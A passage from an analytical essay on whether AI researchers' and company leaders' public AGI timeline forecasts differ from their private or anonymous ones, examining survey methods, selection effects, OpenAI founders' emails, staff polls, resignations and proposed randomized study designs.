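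| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Confidential panel, April and May 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if this century |
| Anthropic staff | Company's own poll, August 2026 | Nobel-level discovery | 91% by 2030 |

Hinton and Bengio's public range ends four years before the anonymous median. If academics hid short timelines, their public forecasts would tend to be later than the anonymous ones. But these two are a poor test of that claim. Both were already famous and didn't need a hiring committee's approval, so they could make a forecast that might have damaged a doctoral student's career. They also wanted to warn people, which is one reason AI Impacts expected early dates to reach the public more often.

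The gap is much larger for company leaders. Amodei's nearest dates and Legg's central guess are more than 20 years earlier than the experts' median. Preference falsification would produce a gap in this direction if leaders privately expect AGI later than they say, but the milestones are very different. Legg's minimal AGI only has to do what people typically can. The panel's milestone requires AI to beat excellent professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation where AI lags could delay it for years. The experts are also different people from the leaders, and nobody has shown that the leaders privately share the experts' dates.

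Some people with no AI company to please also give early dates, so an early public date doesn't require pressure from an employer. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, gave a median of the end of 2030. His milestone, AI that matches top experts at mental work, is fairly close to the panel's, yet his date is about 20 years earlier. He is still under some pressure, because he has a reputation for short timelines to protect.

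If the gaps for both groups really are negative, they fit the version of the hypothesis in which both academics and company staff hide long timelines to attract money and recruits. They fit at least as well with AI Impacts' explanation that people who expect AGI early speak up more often, which would produce negative gaps even if everyone were honest. The best evidence for the version in which academics hide short timelines comes from the 2022 interviews, but it supports that version only if HLMI is the right comparison.

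Official statements can also lack a specific date to compare. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how AI development has changed. Its last stage, in which future versions of Claude could build and train their successors, is dated "20XX?". Anthropic adds that this could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

The staff poll asked employees to commit to a prediction about 2030, but its best-known question doesn't test Amodei's forecast. He defines powerful AI as AI that would outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, while a system that is brilliant at chemistry but mediocre at running a project might make a single Nobel-level discovery. An employee who expected that discovery by 2030 and powerful AI in 2040 would still be among the 91%.

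The question about people's own jobs is more revealing. Sacher and colleagues found that more than half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with only 5% of US workers. The rest of the staff, fewer than half, expected AI to do less or gave no such estimate. Some of them may do physical work in their jobs, and AI can count as powerful without being able to do that. The others seem to expect slower progress than Amodei does.

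This fits Greenblatt's impression that many people at Anthropic had somewhat later dates than its leaders. It also shows that a fair number of employees were willing to give a less dramatic answer on a form that went to their employer, so the pressure to agree can't have been overwhelming. We can't tell from the poll whether the same employees would give a reporter an earlier date, because it doesn't include any public statements from them.

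## Other reasons why public and anonymous forecasts differ

AI Impacts promised anonymity to everyone who answered its 2023 survey, but the survey still produced two dates for human-level AI that were 69 years apart, 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labour (FAOL). Amodei's nearest date for powerful AI and the median of the 2026 expert panel are only about 23 years apart.

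### What the question asks for

The organisers randomly assigned respondents to the HLMI or FAOL question, so the two groups should have held much the same views. The questions must therefore have caused nearly all of the difference between their forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports gaps of more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too, and the organisers don't know why.

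The two questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, people estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The gap was also much smaller at the 10% probability level, with dates of 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

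Forecasters can also use one name for different milestones. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' definition is much more demanding because it covers every task. Even specialists confuse the two, as when Sarma and colleagues report the 69-year gap from the AI Impacts survey but describe HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's words.

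The format of the question also affects forecasts. AI Impacts asked half of its participants for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

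A reporter's question "When will we have AGI?" resembles the first format, while "Will we have it within ten years?" resembles the second. An academic could therefore tell a reporter 2040, give answers on a fixed-years form that imply 2057, and be honest both times. The academic would seem to an analyst to be hiding a long timeline.

In a third approach, the organisers asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and extended that rate into the future. The median result was 19 years, or 2042.

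Public and anonymous forecasts may also differ because survey participants answer in haste. A chief executive who is asked about AGI every week has probably thought about the answer for longer. AI Impacts estimated that a typical participant finished the whole survey in 16 minutes. The organisers discarded answers from 206 participants who gave HLMI or another milestone a lower probability of arriving by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

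Analysts then have to turn thousands of answers into one date. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting curves to the answers and combining them require judgement. The choice of average can shift the date by decades. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some respondents named very distant years.

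### The dispute over three scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts. The researchers gave panel members three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked them what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match.

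An online critic objected that even the slow scenario was very advanced. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could plan and book a family holiday. Members could not choose a scenario with less progress, and the critic thought calling this one "slow" would lead them to expect more progress. The critic also cited an earlier survey by the institute in which different wording had changed estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about 750,000.

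One of the white paper's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that members only had to pick the nearest scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some members thought AI had already reached the level that "slow" described. The author said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that the panel also answered many questions that didn't depend on the three descriptions. The author thought the factor of 750,000 involved a separate problem, which was how to measure very small probabilities.

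The critic also objected, with more success, that the white paper had presented the predicted shares of the panel as probabilities, so an average answer of 23% for the rapid scenario became a 23% chance of rapid progress. A member who was certain that 30% of the panel would choose "slow" would write 30%, but so would a member who thought that share only slightly more likely than not. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the objection and corrected the wording in the white paper and in *Introducing LEAP*, its post announcing the panel.

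Nobody seems to have given a similar group the same question with a slower bottom scenario, so the size of any effect is unknown. If the critic was right, the wording led the experts to forecast progress that was too fast, which hid part of the gap between their forecasts and those of company leaders. Murphy and colleagues still found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

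### Forecasts go out of date

In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but their dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Dates for AGI therefore seem much less stable than dates for things people can more easily picture.

Other forecasts have moved earlier since the 2023 survey. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. AI Impacts' report on the 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has the words "sooner than we thought" in its full title. A researcher speaking honestly in a 2026 interview will therefore probably give an earlier date than the one in the 2023 survey.

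Forecast dates can also move later, as Kokotajlo's did in 2025. Müller and Bostrom note that predictions of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. A forecaster with that habit would say 2048 in 2023 and 2051 in 2026. The newer public date would then look too late when compared with the same person's answer to an old survey.

### Who puts a date on record

AI Impacts gives five reasons why early predictions reach the public more often. One is that people rarely bother to state what they think everyone already believes. For example, "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably doesn't reflect what most people think. This tendency favours unusual dates, whether very early or very late.

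The other four reasons favour only early dates: people worry more about AI if they expect it soon, record-keepers overlook negative predictions such as Kapor's, people who see no reason to mention AI leave nothing to record, and optimists are more likely to become experts.

Which dates seem unusual depends on the audience, though. Legg's forecast of 2028 was surprising in 2011, whereas at an AI company in 2026 a forecast of 2060 would be surprising. If a few employees who expect AGI in 2060 start writing blogs, company staff's public forecasts will become later on average, even though nobody has become more candid or changed their mind.

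### Who answers a survey

Hubert Dreyfus, who had been criticising AI in public since 1965, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, and he called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. The anonymous data therefore omit his scepticism, which is on the public record. If many sceptics do the same, the anonymous dates will be too early to represent the field, and academics will seem to be hiding short timelines even if none are.

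Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether people who hadn't replied to their survey had different views from those who had. They randomly chose 28 nonrespondents from two groups, the participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI and the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and pressed them by personal email to reply. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about 25 years earlier than their group's median. The conference participant's date was later than that group's median but earlier than its mean.

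Müller and Bostrom reported no sign of later dates among people who didn't reply, but cautioned that the sample was very small. The other 25 people are a bigger problem, because anyone who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire was probably among them.

Some groups were also much more likely to answer than others. Replies came from 65% of the people at two conferences on AGI, 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of a Greek professional association. The AGI group had a median of 2040, and the other two had 2050. This didn't distort the result much. Weighting the medians of all four groups by the number of people invited, instead of the number who replied, moves their average only from about 2045 to about 2048.

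AI Impacts has faced similar criticism. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in its 2023 survey and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and some required him to assume that someone would eventually build HLMI.

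Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She guessed that the people who answered would be more junior and keener to be heard. She also complained that the organisers had left out the conferences on AI ethics.

Katja Grace defended the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so people had little chance to decide whether to take part based on their opinions. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. But Grace knew of a few researchers who had declined because of their views. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up a tenth of those who didn't respond,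 though she doubted it was that many.

Mitchell was partly right about who responds. The organisers looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invitees overall, and people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. However, neither citations nor years in the field made a significant difference to the dates people gave for HLMI.

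Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. Weighting the answers to correct for their lower response rate would move the overall forecast only about a year earlier.

These checks cover only the traits that outsiders can look up, and most of Grace's defence concerns the survey's estimates of extinction risk, not its timelines. About 85% of the people invited didn't respond, so half of the respondents make up only about 7.5% of the people invited. If the people who didn't respond think very differently, the field's actual estimate could differ from 2047 by decades.

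Different groups can give very different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey whose participants were, roughly, junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years before the AI authors' date.

### Who works at an AI company, and what they see there

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to join a company trying to build it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI by 2032. If 20% of them join AI companies but only 5% of the other 800 do, the companies hire 40 people from each group. Half of the companies' researchers then expect AGI by 2032, compared with 17% of researchers elsewhere, even though nobody has changed or hidden a belief.

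Measuring this effect would require knowing what employees expected before they applied. The nearest available figure is the ten-year difference between the forecasts of AGI conference participants and those of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. People who choose to attend a conference on AGI are probably somewhat like people who choose to work on it, but the comparison is loose.

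New employees then spend their days among colleagues who expect AGI soon, and may sincerely come to agree because the arguments are good. But in a tournament cited by Sarma and colleagues, experts and superforecasters still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. The participants, however, were not colleagues who saw the same unpublished results every day.

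Company staff can also use models before the public sees them. How much this affects their forecasts relative to outsiders' depends on how much outsiders will change their minds when they see the same models. At the rate forecasts changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a six-month lead would make staff's dates for HLMI about five and a half years earlier than other people's. At the rate between 2016 and 2022, when the date moved by only one year, the difference would be about a month.

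Direct experience can mislead people too. In a 2025 METR trial described by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the programmers' mistake was sincere. Company staff who overrate AI's help in the same way will give early dates for AGI both to reporters and in anonymous surveys.

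### Taking one gap apart

A table in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists Dario Amodei's prediction for AGI as 2026–2027. The 2023 survey's date for HLMI is 2047, 20 years after the end of that range. If preference falsification explained the whole difference, Amodei would privately expect AGI in 2047.

Amodei's 2024 essay gave only the early end of his forecast. The closest match in the survey is 2027, the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving, so this comparison shows no gap between public and anonymous forecasts that needs explaining.

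Anthropic's blog post says "we expect", which is some reason to treat early 2027 as a median instead. In that case the gap is 20 years, and several causes may each explain part of it.

| Cause | Years it might explain | Basis for the upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| Definition (powerful AI needs no body, HLMI covers every task) | Unknown | None |
| Date of the forecast | 0 to 8 | Change on Metaculus from 2023 to 2025 |
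| Question format | 0 to 7 | The fixed-probabilities group's date of 2040 |
| Selection into speaking | 0 to 9 | AI Impacts' estimate of less than a decade |
| Selection into answering | 0 to 1, or unknown | Respondents who studied in Asia |
| Selection into jobs | 0 to 10 | AGI conference participants and most-cited authors |
| Influence from colleagues | Unknown | None |
| Unreleased models | 0 to 5 | Six-month lead at the 2022–2023 rate |
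| Preference falsification | Whatever is left | None |

The figures come from other people in other years, so they are only a rough guide to Amodei's case. If all the known causes are at the bottom of their ranges, falsification could account for up to 20 years. If they are all at the top, they add up to 40 years. They can't all be that large, because Amodei would then have to believe that AGI arrived in 2007. Some of the causes also overlap, since people who join an AI company because they expect AGI soon are more likely to say so in public.

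Moderate values still support almost any conclusion. If the date of the forecast explains eight years of the gap, the question format seven and unreleased models five, falsification explains none of it. If the date explains three years, selection into jobs explains five and the other causes explain nothing, falsification explains the remaining 12, and Amodei would privately expect AGI in 2039. Both sets of values fit the known facts, which give only one equation for nine unknowns.

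The gap also depends on which anonymous forecast the analyst uses for comparison. Amodei's 2027 is 89 years earlier than the date for full automation of labor (FAOL), but only three years earlier than the date from the junior professionals Epoch AI describes.

Better measurements of the other causes would narrow the range but wouldn't reveal what Amodei privately believes, because people disagree even when they share a definition, a date and a question format. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the expert panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. If a 12-year gap remained after every correction, Amodei might be exaggerating, or he might just expect AGI 12 years earlier than most experts do.

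## The same people in private and in public

Comparing what one person says in private and in public is a better test for exaggeration than comparing Amodei's dates with other experts', which can't separate exaggeration from differences in training, employer and taste for bold forecasts. Few comparisons of private and public statements are possible, since private forecasts rarely reach outsiders. Most of the documented ones concern OpenAI, because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the lawsuit made years of the founders' emails public.

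### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

The online compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains emails from the court documents and others that OpenAI published in 2024. Its most detailed forecast is from July 2017, when Sutskever wrote to Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. Sutskever thought that in as little as four years a single overnight experiment could use enough computing power to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if OpenAI had the right algorithm. Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years, so AGI could arrive as early as 2023 to 2025.

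Sutskever also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which was far too early. He expected OpenAI to solve the problem of adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool an AI system, by the end of the following month. Ten months after that deadline, Brockman told Congress that researchers still had to solve it.

These forecasts were private, but Sutskever had a reason to make them sound exciting. In the same email he asked for OpenAI's cluster to grow from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and Musk was the main funder. The compilation doesn't include any date Sutskever gave publicly in 2017, so we can't tell from it whether he would have told a newspaper the same thing.

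Musk may have deliberately made his private forecasts too early. In February 2016 he wrote that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. He added that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, and that he wanted OpenAI's staff to feel great urgency. Following that rule would lead him to give early dates even to close colleagues.

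### Brockman's email and his testimony

The closest match is from Brockman, who made a private and a public statement about timelines less than five months apart. On 31 January 2018, Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google, and threatened to reduce his involvement. Brockman replied that evening that he and Sutskever could "convince reputable people that AGI can really happen in the next ≤10 years", and that those people were willing to donate and very keen to invest.

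The public statement comes from *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, which Brockman prepared for a hearing of two House subcommittees. The hearing's charter, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), gives the date as 26 June 2018.

| | Email to Musk, January 2018 | Written testimony, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| When AGI could come | Within ten years | Perhaps sooner than people commonly believe |
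| What it still needs | OpenAI has a "credible path" and knows of a small number of limitations to overcome | More computing power might be enough, or it might take a new breakthrough; "we don't know" |
| What Brockman wanted | Money, board members and a much larger OpenAI | Government measurement of AI progress and international coordination |

The private version sounds more confident and in effect names a year, 2028. If Brockman was falsifying anything in public, he was hiding a short timeline, whereas the hypothesis is that company staff hide long ones. In his spoken answers, which the U.S. House of Representatives published as a transcript, he also compared thinking about AGI in 2018 to thinking about the internet in the late 1950s. He then said the changes would come much faster this time, but a listener who remembered only the comparison might have expected AGI to take half a century.

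However, the two statements don't contradict each other. A person who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years can tell an investor that it could happen by then and tell Congress that it would be unwise to be confident either way. The email also describes what Brockman could persuade donors of, which may not be his own median estimate. And he did argue to Congress that AGI might come early, pointing out that the computing power behind the largest AI systems had been doubling every three and a half months.

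The email supports the 2019 critic's argument that early dates bring in money, because Brockman listed the ten-year claim and the investors' enthusiasm together, as results of the same conversations. It doesn't show that he disbelieved the claim, since people also raise money by telling investors things they believe.

In his testimony, Brockman accused other people of something close to preference falsification. He said many established voices in the field had tried to combat panic by saying AGI was nothing to worry about or "unfathomably far off". He named nobody, and they may have been sincere, since a professor who really expects AGI in 2100 may also want to calm people.

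In April 2018, between the email and the hearing, Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who kept Musk informed, wrote to him about a conversation with Altman. OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota had improved sharply, which was apparently making staff worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. If Brockman shared that worry, then by June he privately expected AGI earlier than he had said in his email, and the gap between what he believed and what he told Congress was larger than the documents show. But the report passed from staff to Altman to Zilis before it reached Musk, and it contains no dates.

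### Private emails have audiences too

An email to a funder is a poor measure of belief if the funder likes early dates. Suppose a founder believes that AGI will arrive in 2035, and that the pressure k in the earlier formula for shading a date is one half in every setting. The founder says 2032 in an email to an investor who would like to hear 2026, and 2040 in public to a committee that regards 2050 as the respectable answer. An analyst who took the email as the founder's real belief would conclude that the public date was eight years too late. In fact, the public date was five years too late and the email was three years too early.

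In September 2017, during private negotiations over who would control OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had kept quiet about several important concerns because they feared that raising them would lower the two men's opinion of them or end the partnership. One concern was that Musk could end up with absolute control over AGI.

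Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and that discussions were over. According to Zilis, Altman said he had lost a lot of trust in the two men and had found their messages childish at times. This is the best-documented case of the kind of pressure Kuran describes, with a fear of disapproval, a period of silence and then a penalty for speaking. But the exchange was about control of the company, and nobody in it disagreed about when AGI would arrive.

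The emails also show the founders fitting public statements to their audience. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". Two months later Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He said that this was best for the world in the short term but might not be later, because some technology could be dangerous. His draft didn't mention recruitment.

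Some of the most useful evidence is probably not in the emails. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he would rather share his thoughts about fundraising and hardware in person than in writing. A reader of the compilation commented that powerful people in other leaked emails do their most sensitive business by phone.

The emails from Sutskever and Brockman that mention dates for AGI both come from sets that OpenAI (2024) selected and published in blog posts defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI argued that the founders, including Musk, had realised they would need billions of dollars to build AGI and had agreed to set up a for-profit company. Emails in which the founders expect AGI soon and ask for money support that argument. If they also wrote emails doubting that AGI was near, OpenAI had little reason to publish them.

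### What OpenAI's employees bet on

OpenAI's employees used to vote every year on when AGI would arrive. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reported that half of them bet it was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. Individual estimates varied widely, and most people treated the vote as a fun way to bond.

Half of AI researchers at large would have picked a much later date. In the AI Impacts surveys before and after the vote, they gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by about 2060. OpenAI defined AGI less strictly, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which explains part of the 25-year difference. Still, the vote suggests that OpenAI's staff weren't just repeating short timelines to please the public. Many seem to have held such timelines among themselves too, although colleagues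 have their own norms that can affect a vote, and some people may have answered as a joke.

The staff's date of 2035 was also seven years later than the 2028 date Brockman mentioned to Musk. The hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, with leaders naming an earlier date to investors than employees name to each other. But a single employee could have believed both dates, because 2035 is roughly a median and 2028 was a year by which AGI "can" happen.

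### The goals OpenAI made public

In October 2025, OpenAI announced two goals it had been using internally, an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman offered the second goal in place of a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone.

A goal differs from a forecast, and Altman said OpenAI might completely fail to reach this one. Managers often set targets they expect to miss, because a hard target makes people work faster. The Information nevertheless described the dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Anyone who later uses the article as a record of Pachocki's timeline will credit him with more confidence than a goal implies. Greenblatt seems to have distinguished goals from forecasts, since he didn't count OpenAI's goals as an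 official AGI timeline in his analysis for Redwood Research, published shortly after the announcement.

Eleven months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached the first goal on time, by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, however, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI kept March 2028 as the date for the automated researcher.

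Publishing an internal goal closes one possible gap between private and public statements, since outsiders now hear the same date as the staff. But outsiders still don't know how likely the staff think that date is. An employee who gives the automated researcher a 30% chance by March 2028 and one who gives it 80% can both work towards the goal without misleading anyone. A yearly vote like the one Hao described, with the results published next to the goals, would show how much the staff's estimates differ.

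### What people said after they left

If company staff hide long timelines to protect their jobs and shares, they should give later dates for AGI once they have left. But the best-known former employees have given early ones. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo, after leaving OpenAI, thought the company was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready to handle it. He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. Pressure not to discuss those risks would be more likely to lead employees to hide short timelines than long ones.

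The most widely read example is the post of 8 September 2026 in which Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. It had more than 150 million views two days later, according to Forlini (2026). Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reported that he also said executives and senior researchers often sound measured in public but express sharper fear in private.

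This is a direct claim that the same people speak differently in private and in public, but it concerns how afraid they are. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secret beliefs, and told Time that people only had to look at the chief executives' public statements. He may have meant that the leaders admit the danger in public, but more calmly than they do in private.

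Two of Coxon's former colleagues then confirmed parts of his account under their own names, while still working at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Hubinger and Marks may have felt safer speaking once Coxon had, as in Kuran's example of the ten people, though more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow down automated AI development.

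Readers can infer little from such statements about risk about when someone expects powerful AI to arrive. An employee who gives powerful AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2036, and a 40% chance of killing everyone if it does, puts the risk at 10%. Another employee who is certain that it will arrive by 2036, but gives it only a 10% chance of killing everyone, puts the risk at 10% too. The first employee's median arrival date is later than 2036, while the second's could be 2028.

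Coxon told Wired that colleagues had privately called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). If that is typical, many of Anthropic's staff have short timelines in private as well as in public. That is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's impression, in late 2025, that few people there expected powerful AI as early as Amodei did, though AI improved a great deal over the next ten months and staff may have changed their views. Coxon had also been at Anthropic for only four months, and colleagues who shared his worries were probably the most likely to discuss them with him.

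Mills's finances make him a better witness than most. He reported that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he can't profit if predicting early AGI raises the company's value. But he still owned shares in OpenAI. He was also thinking of becoming an independent commentator, and readers interested in a man who resigned in alarm will probably expect a short timeline from him.

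Neither Kokotajlo nor Coxon clearly changed his timeline when he left. Kokotajlo had already published short timelines while he worked at OpenAI, and Coxon was little known until he resigned, so it is hard to tell whether his timeline changed. Both men spoke more openly about danger and about their employers after leaving, but people didn't always have to leave to speak openly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki, while still OpenAI's chief scientist, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules the same week that Coxon resigned.

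In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in response to the same new AI systems. Hinton left Google that year, but Bengio stayed at his university, so the new systems explain Hinton's change without assuming that leaving Google freed him to speak.

Employees who think the predicted AGI dates are too early tend to leave quietly, so a lack of former employees arguing publicly for long timelines is weak evidence that employees don't expect them.

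Anonymous quotations from current staff could fill the gap, but journalists choose which ones to print. Suppose that one employee in five privately thinks the company's date is much too early. A reporter who talks to ten randomly chosen employees has an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. If four in five think so, the chance is almost 100%. The article could carry the same quotation in both cases, so readers could not tell whether it represented a small minority or most of the company.

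## Study designs that could isolate the effect of being named

Economists have looked for an effect of publishing forecasters' names, but only by comparing two existing surveys. Owen Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) examines the year-end forecasts of unemployment, output and consumer prices that Business Week printed under forecasters' names. Lamont suspected that forecasters use their published predictions to look more able than they are. His sample covered 118 economists and 15 statistical models from 1971 to 1992, according to *The Numbers Game* (The University of Chicago Magazine, 1996).

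Lamont reasoned that if forecasters cared only about accuracy, their age should not affect how far they strayed from the average forecast. But with every ten years of experience, their growth forecasts moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus, when growth itself is often only 2 or 3%. The bolder forecasts were also less accurate. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little, but the 11 who founded consulting firms under their own names became much bolder. Lamont attributed this to owners wanting publicity more than employees do. Founders of AI companies may likewise respond to publicity differently from their engineers, although there are too few founders for a large survey.

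Tom Stark repeated the test in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997). That survey, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, publishes forecasts without names. His results contradicted Lamont's, and he argued that a difference in the surveys' methods could explain both results. The obvious candidate is that only Business Week printed names. But the two surveys also had different panels, and both tests measure only whether boldness grows with experience, so they would miss any distortion that beginners and veterans share.

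Later work makes the contrast harder to interpret. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012) explain in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that a forecaster who wants to seem well informed has a reason to stay near the consensus, while one who competes to be the most accurate has a reason to exaggerate, because the winner gets most of the attention. They estimated that forecasters in Business Week's growth forecasts from 1972 to 2004 gave their private information about twice the weight an honest forecaster would. Overconfidence would produce the same pattern. They also suggest that older forecasters may be bolder because they are surer of their own ability.

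Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts varied even more in the anonymous survey than in a named one, and thought forecasters might be exaggerating more when anonymous. The difference could also mean that printing names pushes forecasters towards the consensus. They also warn that forecasters often seem to send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have already prepared for publication. Changing the numbers takes effort, and the survey's editor might notice. Similarly, a chief executive who has told a conference that AGI will arrive in 2028 may write 2028 on every survey, named or anonymous.

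Nobody appears to have published a study that randomly varies whether AI researchers' forecasts carry their names, or one that hides individual answers through a list experiment or randomized response. The nearest attempt is *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), for which Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions about the danger of AI to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks. Of the 44 who replied, 27 gave an affiliation. None of them named DeepMind, although the survey had gone there too. But respondents chose whether to name an employer, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't, and the questions were about risk, not dates.

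One participant in the online discussion of Bensinger's survey described unintentionally giving unusually low probabilities of transformative AI within ten years to people who seemed likely to be put off by high ones. The participant noticed this after two such conversations. An experiment could show how common this kind of unintentional shading is.

### Letting chance decide whose name appears

In the most direct design, researchers agree to answer a few questions about AI before learning whether their names will be published. The organisers then randomly assign half of them to answer under their names and half to answer anonymously, and tell them which group they are in before they answer. Because the groups are random, they should hold much the same beliefs, so naming is the likely cause of any difference too large to be chance. The organisers do have to publish the names, because researchers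 who discover that a survey didn't do so won't believe the next one that says it will.

Many people will refuse to answer by name. Dropping them from the analysis would bias the comparison, because the researchers who remained in the named group would be the ones least worried about publicity. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, took a similar precaution in its experiments by comparing how often people in each group skipped a question or answered "don't know".

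Here is an invented result for 1,000 academics, whom the organisers ask whether AGI will probably arrive by 2035.

| Answer | Anonymous group | Named group |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 192 | 128 |
| No | 288 | 272 |
| Refused | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

Among those who answered, 40% of the anonymous group and 32% of the named group said they expect AGI by 2035, a difference of 8 percentage points. As a share of all 500 people in each group, the figures are 38.4% and 25.6%, a difference of 12.8 points. The larger difference is the better estimate because it compares complete groups. It means naming stopped about 64 of the 500 people in the named group from saying they expect AGI by that date.

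The table doesn't show how many of the 64 lied, because it is consistent with none of them lying and with all of them lying. If naming led 64 believers and 16 doubters to refuse, everyone who answered was honest. If all 80 extra refusals came from doubters, 64 believers must have said no when they would have said yes anonymously.

Asking people why they refused would help a little, because it could distinguish employees whose company must approve every public statement from those who fear their colleagues' opinions. The organisers could also add a group whose named answers are shown only to other participants. If that group answered like the anonymous one, researchers would seem to fear the public more than their peers.

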